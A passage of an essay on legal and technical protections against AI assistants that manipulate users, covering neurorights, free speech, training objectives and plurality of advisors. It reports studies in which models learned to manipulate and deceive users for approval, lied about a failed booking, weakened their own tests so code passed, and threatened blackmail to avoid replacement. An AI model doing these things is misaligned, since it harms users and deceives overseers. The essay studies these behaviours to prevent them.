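The amendment's general wording on mental integrity might let a Chilean argue that a manipulative AI assistant violates the constitution. But its specific protection covers only brain activity, and the Emotiv case was also limited to brain activity.

American states have passed narrower laws. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* lists four that give neural data special protection and notes that there is no comparable federal law. The state laws differ in how they define neural data.

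| State | What the law covers | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Measurements of activity in the brain, spinal cord or other nerves | Excludes anything inferred from non-neural information |
| Colorado | The same measurements | Applies only if a company uses or means to use the data to identify someone |
| Connecticut | Measurements of activity in the brain or spinal cord | Excludes other nerves |
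| Montana | Data from neurotechnology, under a law on genetic privacy | Excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation |

California's exclusion matters most for chatbots. A company could infer much about a user's fears, loyalties and principles from a year of conversations, but neither the conversations nor the inferences would count as neural data. Ordinary privacy law may still cover the conversations as personal information. That would give the user rights over the company's records of what she said, but not over what the chatbot told her.

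UNESCO adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. According to Stanford Law School, the Recommendation calls on states to prevent uses of neurotechnology that facilitate coercive control, unlawful surveillance or manipulation. But it isn't binding, and it covers only neurotechnology, so it doesn't apply to an assistant that only exchanges text with its user.

Spain is one of two European countries that have come closer to protecting minds from persuasion. Shaheed reports that its Constitutional Court found that political microtargeting, which uses personal data to tailor messages to small groups, threatened the constitutional principle of ideological freedom. The court struck down a provision that had let parties collect people's political opinions from the internet. This protected voters from manipulation by restricting the data campaigns could use, without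 restricting their messages.

France has gone further. Since 2001, a law aimed mainly at cults has made it a crime to exploit someone in a state of psychological subjection caused by serious or repeated pressure or by techniques likely to distort their judgement. In 2024, parliament also made it a crime to put or keep someone in that state. Neither offence requires a brain device, so both could in principle apply to someone who used a chatbot to do this. But prosecutors must show that the victim's health suffered seriously or that the victim did, or failed to do, something seriously harmful to themselves. The woman's case would fail this test for the same reason it fails the AI Act's.

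Her children may have a better claim. In 2021, as Shaheed reports, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child called on states to identify and ban digital practices that manipulate or interfere with children's thinking. It mentioned automated systems that influence children's behaviour or emotions. This guidance is not law, but unlike most neurorights, it plainly covers software that works only through conversation.

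### Too many rights

Bublitz opposes the Neurorights Initiative's proposals, although he supports legal protection for the mind. He worries that if every important interest becomes a human right, human rights will lose their special force, a problem known as rights inflation. Human rights also limit what elected majorities may decide, so he thinks anyone who proposes a new one has to show that it is necessary.

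Ienca and Andorno reply that their four rights pass the usual tests. They cite the legal scholar Philip Alston, who says that a new human right should reflect a fundamentally important value, add something to existing law, be able to attract broad international agreement and be precise enough to create identifiable duties. Cognitive liberty clearly reflects an important value, but it is less clear that it adds anything to existing law. Ienca and Andorno argue that it cannot be reduced to existing rights because all other freedoms depend on it. But people have said the same of freedom of thought since 1948, when a French delegate called it the origin of all other rights.

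The Neurorights Initiative argues that existing rights cannot deal with neurotechnology because nobody could have imagined it in 1948. Bublitz answers that human rights are abstract so that they can apply to cases nobody foresaw. Istace, in *Protecting the mental realm*, also recommends examining what existing rights protect before making strong claims for new ones. The Emotiv case gives some support to both sides. Chile's constitution already protected mental integrity and privacy before 2021, so the court might have reached the same result without the amendment. But the amendment singles out brain data for special care, which probably made the case easier to win.

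For chatbots, existing rights are a better starting point than neurorights. Freedom of thought protects people against impermissible alteration of their thoughts by any means, while most neurorights apply only when a device is involved. Bublitz criticises the neurorights campaign for overemphasising the brain, and points out that most of the problems it wants to solve don't come from neurotechnology. The assistant example supports him, because a right to free will that applied only to neurotechnologies would protect the woman from a headset that made her more deferential, but not from an assistant that did the same with words.

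### Vagueness

However, existing rights are no more precise. In *The mystery of mental integrity*, Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues (2023) find it uncertain what mental integrity is and why it matters. International law does not define "thought". According to Shaheed, Farahany limits the term to mental content of some substance and excludes emotions, inclinations and preferences, while others consider emotions part of thinking. On Farahany's definition, an app that only made people like its owner more might not alter a thought. The woman's principle would count as a thought under either definition, since she can state it and give reasons for it.

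Defenders can reply that courts make abstract rights precise case by case, as they did with privacy. This reply is fair when the worst a company faces is an order to delete data, but less convincing when someone may go to prison.

Douglas and Forsberg (2021) describe a proposal by Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel for a legal right to mental self-determination, which would include freedom from mental manipulation. Bublitz and Merkel also proposed making severe interference with other people's minds a crime. Italy once had a similar crime, *plagio*, the reduction of a person to a state of total subjection. In 1968 a court sentenced Aldo Braibanti, a gay Communist writer, to nine years in prison for supposedly subjecting two young men to his will. One of them, his partner, denied it. The Constitutional Court struck down the law in 1981 because the crime was too vague to prove or disprove.

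The case shows how authorities can use a law against capturing minds to prosecute people whose influence they dislike. Any such law would also face a difficulty with the woman in the example, because she too would deny that anyone had manipulated her. The prosecutors in Rome wrongly treated that kind of denial as a symptom. To avoid their mistake, a court needs evidence of what the influencer did, such as a count of what the assistant left out, and shouldn't rely on how strange the resulting opinions seem.

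### Free speech

A right against hidden slant would limit what a company's product may say about public matters, the speech courts protect most strongly. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said a platform's choice of which posts to show can be protected expression, and the government may not override it to produce a balance it prefers. The assistant's owner could argue that choosing which of its 100 decisions to mention is the same kind of choice.

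It is unclear whether this argument would succeed. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. The Supreme Court also left open how its reasoning applies to algorithms that respond only to what users do. If the assistant became slanted because training rewarded it for keeping users, its owner could hardly call the slant an editorial judgement. The owner would have a stronger free speech claim if it had ordered the slant, even though that would be worse conduct.

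The objection rests on users' rights as well as the company's. Users have a right to receive information, and Shaheed notes that people develop their thoughts by exchanging them, so restrictions on expression may also stifle thinking. One group told him that freedom of thought does not "shield the individual from the thoughts of others". He also reports warnings that states might use a duty to create good conditions for thinking as an excuse to control the media and run propaganda or re-education campaigns. A government with the power to punish assistants for distorting people's minds might use it first against those that mention its failures.

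The best reply to the free speech objection is to regulate concealment rather than opinion, for instance through a duty to disclose interests like the one many doctors have. An AI assistant's owner could still praise itself freely in advertisements, and could even sell an openly partisan assistant, but it could not sell one that secretly served someone else's interests. This removes much of the conflict, although courts would still have to decide when an omission amounts to a hidden slant.

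It also helps to invoke other rights alongside freedom of thought. The inner part of freedom of thought is absolute, so a court that found a violation could not weigh the owner's freedom of expression against it. The court would have to do all the weighing earlier and less openly, when it decided what counted as manipulation. Under the right to private life, a European court could accept that the slant interfered with the woman's mind and then ask whether free speech justified allowing the slant.

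### Rights against private companies

Human rights treaties bind states, not the company that owns the assistant. Shaheed asks technology companies to consider how their products might violate freedom of thought, to report regularly on the problems and to allow independent research. He bases this on the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not binding, so a company that had deliberately slanted its assistant would presumably not comply.

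However, states can have a duty to protect people from companies. The Covenant's right to privacy covers interference by private parties, and governments must pass laws against such interference. If freedom of thought worked the same way, a government that let companies manipulate their users freely would be in breach. The woman would still depend on her government to pass such a law. Stanford Law School notes that human rights may remain aspirations without domestic legislation and enforcement. Some legal systems let people enforce constitutional rights directly against companies, as Girardi did in Chile.

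Girardi's case was unusually simple because he knew what his headset recorded and who held the recordings, and the court could fix the problem by ordering the recordings deleted. A court couldn't order anyone to delete a principle that the woman now holds as her own. At most, it could order the owner to tell her about the 38 bad decisions that the assistant left out, and she might still think that the owner knows best after reading the list.

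## Training AI systems so that they gain nothing by changing their users

A court can't restore the woman's old principles, so it would be better to prevent the change while the assistant is still in training. This may be possible if nobody ordered the slant and it emerged because training rewarded the assistant for keeping users. Researchers have proposed several ways to train a system so that it gets no extra reward for changing what people want. All of them reduce performance somewhat, and most require working out how the person's values would have developed without the system, which is hard to do.

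### How changing people can pay

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system tries actions, each action earns a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. If the reward comes from people's reactions, and the system's actions affect how people will react later, training can favour actions that change people. This can happen even if nobody asks for it and the system has no concept of manipulation.

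Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set this out formally. In simplified notation, a person has a preference state θₜ on day t, which covers everything that affects her reactions, including her beliefs and moods. The system takes an action aₜ. Her reaction produces a reward R, which depends on both, and the action also helps to determine her preference state the next day. Training aims for the highest total over a horizon of H days:

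R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + … + R(θ_H, a_H)

No term in this sum measures whether the change from θ₁ to θ_H was good for her. Her preference state affects the sum only through the rewards it leads to.

Suppose a system that serves a user's present tastes earns 0.6 a day. It could instead spend 20 days showing her things she likes less, at 0.3 a day, and so reshape her tastes until every later day earns 0.9. For any horizon of at least 20 days, the totals are:

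- Serving: 0.6 × H
- Reshaping: 0.3 × 20 + 0.9 × (H − 20) = 0.9 × H − 12

Over 100 days, reshaping the user earns 78 points and serving the user earns 60. Reshaping falls 6 points behind in the first 20 days, then gains 0.3 points a day relative to serving, so the break-even horizon is 40 days.

Carroll and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. They considered simple cases in which a person has two possible preference states and can't return from the second to the first. If the second state allows a higher average reward in the long run, then over a long enough horizon the best strategy is always to cause the change, because any reward lost in causing it is lost only once, while the gain continues.

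The assistant could face similar incentives. If users who trust its owner stay longer or complain less, answers that build this trust may earn more over a year than balanced answers, even if users like the balanced answers slightly more at first.

### Language models trained on users' approval

Training on users' approval can make language models manipulative, at least in simulations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes further training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models. The model learned to encourage users to take drugs or steal when they approved of such encouragement. It also learned to tell users that a ticket booking had succeeded when an error had prevented it.

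In another setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that those who tried it would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. This setting is the closest to the assistant example because the model influenced people by omission and the reward came from what they did afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that the setting is unrealistic.

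Manipulation also emerged in a version of the experiment where only 2% of users approved of harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave everyone else proper advice. The models' scores on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity often did not change.

Two countermeasures worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

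These conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the models did not become noticeably more harmful. The experiments showed that models can learn to exploit people's reactions, but none showed a model giving up reward for weeks to reshape someone's tastes.

There is some evidence that real feedback has the same weakness. Developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its predictions as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested such models on 360 prompts written to lead an assistant to take over the user's judgement. Even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored answers that did this above answers that did not.

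Some newer methods depend even more on users noticing that something is wrong. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that adapts to each user with a reward computed from the user's next message. If the user continues without correcting the answer or repeating a preference, the system treats the answer as more successful. The woman in the assistant example never thinks to object, so her messages would produce high rewards.

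Personalisation has benefits, though. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a model trained on everyone's averaged preferences fits nobody well and serves minorities worst. She accepts that personalised models might manipulate users or lock in their present values, and proposes limits that would apply to every user's model. Such limits would work best against harms that are easy to recognise in a single answer, and a slant in the assistant's answers is not easy to recognise that way.

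### Shorter horizons

In the worked example, a developer could remove the incentive to reshape the user by training the system over a horizon of fewer than 40 days. Over 30 days, serving the user earns 18 and reshaping the user earns only 15. But a short horizon also stops a system from learning to do useful things that take time, such as teaching someone algebra.

Training a system only on immediate results can even encourage some harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues cite clickbait, which gets a click today but makes people trust later recommendations less. Training on one click at a time doesn't account for that loss of trust. YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

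The system may also be optimized over a longer horizon than the developer thinks. Suppose a company trains its assistant on single answers, but tests several versions for 90 days and keeps the one with the most loyal users. At the rates in the worked example, a version that reshaped people's tastes would score 69 and one that served their existing tastes would score 54, so the company would select for reshaping even though it hadn't trained for it.

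*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a method that aims to keep the benefits of planning without training the system over a long horizon. The method trains the system only on the immediate reward for each step, which includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. The forecast must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. The system can therefore learn to take preparatory steps that the overseer understands and approves of, but it gains nothing from a plan that succeeds in ways the overseer did not foresee.

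In one test, a language model wrote checks for a computer program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write checks so easy that almost any program would pass. With the new method, it scored lower on its own checks, but its programs did better on independent checks.

The woman's loyalty in December would then add nothing to the assistant's reward for a slanted answer in March. However, the method cannot prevent the assistant from flattering or misleading someone who rates its answer immediately. It also prevents a system from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. The researchers do not recommend it for today's systems, because they consider the risks of those systems too limited to justify losing such strategies. They were thinking mainly of strategies that no human could follow, and the assistant's slant is much simpler.

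### Penalties for changing preferences

Developers could also keep the long horizon but penalize the system for changing users' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a method for systems that choose what to show people, such as video feeds. They first train a model on records of past use to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They then train the recommender on the sum of three scores: ordinary engagement, how much users would have valued the same items with their original preferences, and how much they would have valued them with the preferences they would have developed "naturally".

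The worked example shows the effect of adding only the first of these extra scores. Suppose the user's original tastes would rate the later material at 0.1 a day, although her new tastes rate it at 0.9. Serving her existing tastes yields 0.6 a day on each score, or a total of 120 over 100 days. Reshaping them yields 0.3 a day on each score for 20 days, then 0.9 plus 0.1 a day for 80 days. That totals 92, so the system no longer gains by reshaping her tastes. But if her original tastes would have rated the new material at 0.5, reshaping would still win by 124 to 120. The penalty reduces the gain from changing people but does not always eliminate it.

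In the researchers' simulation, a recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement. Adding the other two scores to its training reduced this to 5.28 but raised the sum of all three from 6.33 to 16.05. The higher sum is unsurprising, since the second recommender was trained to maximise it. The roughly 30% fall in engagement matters more, because a company would have to accept a similar loss in a real product. However, the simulated users were designed to give the recommender a reason to manipulate them, so with real users the penalty might reduce engagement less and also prevent less manipulation.

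### Ignoring the gains from changed preferences

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing an AI system's incentive to change its users. It calls part of the world "delicate", such as a person's political beliefs, if it is hard to say what that part should be like and deliberate influence could easily harm it. During training, the developer calculates the reward for each action as if the delicate part had followed its default course. An action can then earn reward through its other effects, but not by changing the person's beliefs or tastes.

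In the worked example, the developer would calculate every day's reward as if the user still had her original tastes. The system would earn 6 points during twenty days of reshaping her tastes and at most 0.6 a day over the remaining 80, for a total of at most 54. Serving her from the start would earn 60, and reshaping would earn less than this approach over any length of time.

The researchers illustrate the idea with a robot that must reach an ice cream before it melts, while a person blocks the short path. An ordinary system learns to push the person into a river. A system trained on a path-specific objective takes the long way round, but if the person happens to fall in, it uses the short path. An assistant trained this way would likewise gain nothing by making the woman deferential, but if she became deferential for some other reason, it might well cater to her deference.

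A system may still change its users after the incentive to do so is removed. In a simulation of news recommendations, the method slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them a little. An assistant might likewise change the woman because its training data contained more praise than criticism of its owner. Removing a reward would not correct that slant, because no reward would have caused it.

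### What would have happened anyway

Both the penalties and the path-specific objectives compare the user with a hypothetical version of the same user after a year without the system's influence. In the 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues approximated this hypothetical user with someone who received random recommendations. Random recommendations are tolerable for videos, but nobody would use an assistant that gave random answers about a medical test. Without the assistant, the woman would have asked her friends, read a newspaper or used a rival assistant, and each might have slanted her view differently. A developer has to choose one of these alternatives as the baseline, and the choice determines what counts as influence.

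Even an accurate baseline might be a bad one. Someone whose neighbours are growing more racist may "naturally" become more racist too. A penalty for departing from that path would discourage an assistant from giving him good reasons to resist. Using his original values as the baseline instead would discourage it from helping him outgrow them.

Carroll and colleagues examined eight possible objectives in their 2024 paper. They differ mainly in whose judgement of the system's actions counts.

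| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The person's at each moment | Changing her pays if the new judgement is more favourable |
| The person's at the end | Changing her can pay immediately, because her earlier objections don't count |
| The person's at the start | Her present values may be locked in |
| The one she would have had without the system | The system can't help her improve on it |
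| The person's at each moment, with no influence on her preferences allowed | The system may be unable to do much at all |
| The person's at the next step only | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
| One ideal judgement chosen in advance | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every judgement she could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option they all accept |

Standard training on human ratings resembles the second of these, because people rate an answer after it has had its chance to influence them. The last, the researchers' own proposal, permits a system to change someone only if none of that person's possible selves would be worse off than if the system had done nothing. In their main example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He would hate this beforehand but want more conspiracies afterwards, so the only acceptable option is to do nothing.

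Developers could ask people how they want their values to develop. Franklin and colleagues argue that any account of acceptable preference change has to include such wishes, but note that people resolve conflicts between their preferences inconsistently, depending on their situation and how the issue is framed. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which rewording a question could by itself shift the preferences people expressed. The researchers treat this as a useful way to get cleaner training data, but it also means that measuring a user's baseline preferences may help shape them.

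MONA doesn't need an explicit baseline, but its overseer has to judge whether each step is good for the user, which implicitly raises the same question. Carroll and colleagues conclude that any objective will either be too cautious or depend on a contestable judgement about which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

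That seems reasonable, and in narrow cases a developer can avoid the problem by comparing answers rather than people. The developer could reward the assistant for answers that reflect the owner's whole record, including the 40 decisions that turned out badly, without having to forecast what the woman would otherwise have come to value. This works only for topics where the developer expects a slant and knows what a balanced answer would contain.

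### Keeping human weaknesses out of the training data

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (Noema, November 2025), law professor Martin Skladany calls for a ban on training AI models on data about human weaknesses. Penn State Dickinson Law's *Professor Martin Skladany proposes 'Datarails' as a new AI safety measure* gives research in behavioural economics and neuroscience as examples of such data. A model that had never been trained on research about the biases that make people overpay would presumably be worse at exploiting them on request. Unlike a reward penalty, the ban would not require predicting anyone's preferences.

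Limiting what models are taught about human weaknesses would probably not achieve much, because they can learn about them from other sources. Skladany begins with a test in which chatbots found evidence of an executive's affair in his emails and threatened to reveal it to avoid being replaced. A model could learn from almost any collection of novels that people fear such exposure. Models can also discover weaknesses by trial and error. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to target susceptible users even when their descriptions did not say that they were gullible.

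The ban would also make assistants less useful. A model that knew nothing about addiction or cognitive biases could not help someone stop gambling or recognise a sales trick. And the assistant in the example needs only to choose which facts to mention, not to exploit any unusual weakness.

### The rules that developers publish

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and parts of these fit the assistant example better than any of the laws do. When OpenAI released a new version of its rules, the Model Spec, in February 2025, it wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that its models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" and be objective by default. The woman's assistant breaks this rule, and nobody would have to show that she had bought anything or suffered harm. That version also barred models from facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views,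 as Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models could not switch off this platform-level rule.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to persuade people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases, and never to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. It is stricter in one respect than the other protections considered so far, because it is explicitly directed against the model's own maker. It tells Claude to refuse help with illegitimate concentrations of power even if Anthropic asks for it. But a year of slightly favourable answers about a company hardly looks like a seizure of power, so Claude might never apply the rule to them.

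OpenAI gives its own instructions more authority. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says OpenAI's models should obey a "chain of command" made up of the Model Spec and any relevant instructions from OpenAI, companies building on the models, and users. The models should not pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own, even if some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. OpenAI bases this on respect for human autonomy. There is a good argument for this, since a model that overrides instructions whenever it thinks it knows better could impose its own values on millions of users. But a model that reliably obeys its owner will also obey if the owner wants it to make users trust the owner more than they should.

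A published rule affects a model only through training, and a reward for conflicting behavior may outweigh it, as happened with safety training in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Outsiders therefore need tests of whether models follow the rules. The rules still help, because they give journalists, customers and employees a specific standard to hold a company to.

### Who can remove these protections

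Whoever trains the model can remove all of these protections. A horizon and the weight of a penalty are numbers in the training code that a developer can change. The developer can also put excluded data back, or rewrite the rules and train the model on the new version. If it made these changes in an update, users would see only somewhat different answers. Anyone with the skill to retrain a freely downloadable model can also remove the protections from their own copy.

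An owner who wanted to change people could reuse some of the tools. The preference-shift penalty requires a model that predicts how each way of treating users will change what they want. Carroll and colleagues built theirs to discourage such changes, but an owner could use it to find and reward the answers that would make users most deferential. Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar predictor in the *Science* study to make chatbots more persuasive about politics.

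## Requiring a plurality of AI advisors

Whoever trains an assistant can remove its protections. But the woman in the assistant example could ask a rival company's assistant about her town's cameras, and her own assistant's owner would have no control over the answer. Governments could therefore protect people by making sure several AI advisors are available to them. How much this would help depends on whether the advisors make different mistakes, whether people consult more than one, and whether they can tell which to believe.

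### Four kinds of plurality

A plurality of AI advisors exists when people can consult several whose owners, training and errors are independent. People also use "plurality" more loosely, for four arrangements that can occur separately.

| Arrangement | What differs | What may stay the same | Would it help the woman? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several owners | Who controls the advisor | Training data and errors | Yes, if their slants differ |
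| Several models | Training | The owner | Little, if one owner slants them all |
| Several viewpoints within one model | The positions in its answers | The owner and the model | Only if the owner lets it criticise the owner |
| Several personas on one interface | Name, tone and role | The owner and the model | Probably not |

In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (October 2026), Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues propose a research agenda for chatbots with several personas. They object to chatbots that give a single finished answer in an authoritative voice, because this hides disagreement and saves users the work of comparing views. In their mock-up, a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher answer the user side by side. They want researchers to vary the number and diversity of personas, follow users over time and compare the results with ordinary chatbots. So far, researchers have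 mostly evaluated plural systems with automated scores or expert ratings.

One model usually produces all the personas. If the assistant's owner had slanted that model, the Skeptic and the Optimist could argue about the cameras and both leave out the same 38 bad decisions. Ghosh and colleagues recognise this danger and insist that plurality be "substantive rather than theatrical". They also cite an experiment in which a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, so four personas with the same slant may be worse than one assistant.

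Researchers working on pluralistic alignment try to make the model itself more varied. In a 2024 paper that Ghosh and colleagues summarise, Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic: it can present the whole range of reasonable answers, adopt particular values on request, or give each answer as often as a given population would. One method combines a large model with small ones, each trained on texts from a different community. This research addresses a real problem, since Sorensen and colleagues found that models' answers had about half as much entropy, a measure of variety, after ordinary alignment training.

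A single model offers limited protection, however. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wanted from an AI system. Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some meant unpopular views. Even a model that satisfied all of them would have one owner. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system perfectly aligned with its operator can do harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's. Protecting people against an AI advisor's owner therefore requires advisors with different owners.

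### Why rivals might protect people

The argument for plurality goes as follows:

1. Advisors with different owners have different distortions.
2. People consult more than one advisor.
3. When advisors disagree, people can tell which one is distorted, or at least become suspicious.
4. So people will discover a distortion that any one owner introduces, and no owner can prevent this.

Having several competing assistants would still offer some protection, though less, if most people used only one. A slanted assistant would influence only its own users, and a few journalists could compare assistants and tell everyone else what they found.

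### How many independent advisors there are

Suppose that k advisors each estimate the share of the owner's decisions that turned out well. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. The average of n fully independent estimates would have an error variance of σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of advisors:

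n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, five advisors count as 5/1.8, or about 2.8. With r = 0.8, they count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2. Adding more advisors would hardly help in the second case, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven companies, judging how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent judges. Using models from different companies made little difference, since models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from rival companies. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same quality. Kohli estimates that groups of people doing the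 same tasks count as four to six independent judges, so hard questions don't fully explain the models' similarity.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

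The formula can also make a group of advisors look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed the same 17, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail only about 2.1% of the problems, so an average over pairs can miss failures that every model shares.

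For the woman, opinions and values matter more than mathematics, and the evidence on these is harder to interpret. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests, such as to write a metaphor about time. Answers from different models averaged 71 to 82% on a measure of similarity in meaning. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply that any two answers to the same request will look similar on this measure. They found that 20 to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas still scored above 80%. Pairs in the original study scored above 80% two to three times as often, so the models do seem to be alike, though less than the first figures suggest.

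Models that give similar answers also may not share an error. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that ten leading models made very similar choices between values, but their average choices matched those of 47 people almost perfectly. Other studies do find a shared leaning. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), all five models were left of centre on economics in English, Spanish and French. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most models give more weight to care and fairness, relative to loyalty, authority and sanctity, than Americans do.

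Models from different companies do differ within this common leaning. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that xAI's Grok was conservative on security but liberal on social justice, a combination no other model had. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites research in which Chinese models favoured centralised government and Western models favoured liberal democracy. Someone who switched between assistants would therefore encounter some disagreement, but would be less likely to discover an assumption that all the assistants share.

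### Slants that rivals don't share

The assistant in the example has a slant that its rivals have no obvious reason to share. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested for such a slant by asking 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories involving those companies. They measured how much more favourably each company's models treated its own controversies, allowing for how they treated other companies and how other models treated the same stories. On a scale where 1 would mean always defending the maker and always condemning its rivals, xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. They found no such bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

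These biases are too small to notice in ordinary conversation. The four companies' newest models were the least biased, either because they are fairer or because they recognised the test. Finke and Casper can't tell whether anyone intended the bias, but they could detect it by comparing rival companies' models. They would have had no such baseline if one company had made all the models.

The high correlations in other studies therefore understate how well plurality would work against favouritism towards an owner. If each of five assistants favours only its owner, four of them have no such bias when the woman asks about the fifth's owner. But this advantage disappears on questions where the owners share an interest. Every AI company might gain if people thought decisions about AI were best left to AI companies, and a second assistant would then repeat the slant of the first.

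### Whether people would ask a second advisor

Access to a rival assistant doesn't help someone who never uses it. After a year, the woman's assistant has information about her work, her health and her children's school that she would have to give a new one from scratch. She also doesn't suspect her assistant, so she has no reason to seek a second opinion.

An occasional second opinion might not change much. Her assistant told her about 30 good decisions and 2 bad ones, a success rate of 94%, when the true rate is 60%. Suppose a fair rival tells her about 8 more decisions, 5 good and 3 bad. If she simply adds these to the total, she has heard of 35 good decisions in 40, or 88%. Even if the rival told her about 32 decisions, 19 of them good, her estimate would fall only to 77%. She gets close to the truth only if the difference between the two assistants' reports makes her distrust the first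 assistant, or if the rival gives her the full record.

People who do consult several advisors may need only a few. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people predict things such as a stranger's income or whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five simulated AI advisors that were each right 70% of the time. People with three advisors did better than people with one, but those with five did no better than those with three. When the advisors agreed, people relied on them too much. One dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. A law would therefore do more good by ensuring that people have two or three truly different advisors than by adding many similar ones to the market.

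### Whether people would believe the right one

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people learned how reliable an AI assistant was only if they got the correct answers afterwards. Nobody gives the woman the correct answer about who should decide on the cameras, so she may not learn how reliable an assistant's advice on that question is.

Counting votes isn't a good way to choose between AI advisors' answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was correct on 98.4% of questions, so someone who consulted all 15 would nearly always see the right answer, but would often have no way of recognising it.

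One of the main objections to relying on plurality is that people may choose whichever advisor flatters them. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that participants rated advisors as less manipulative when they were more sycophantic, meaning that they agreed with participants to please them. Companies might then compete to flatter users, and someone who had come to defer to one company might reject an honest rival as biased.

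Some evidence suggests that people are more open than this. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) let 121 people choose between AI advisors on everyday dilemmas. The most common choice, made in 40% of cases, was an advisor that used the person's own values to argue for the opposite conclusion, rather than one that agreed with both their values and their conclusion. When people chose advisors for new tasks, this preference weakened and they moved towards advisors that agreed with them on both.

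People can apparently tolerate advice they dislike from an advisor that shares their values. This helps someone with a mistaken belief, but it is less useful against value manipulation. By December, the woman's values include deference to the owner, so an advisor that shares her values would also defer to the owner. Having several advisors would protect her better in January, before her values had changed.

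### How a law could require it

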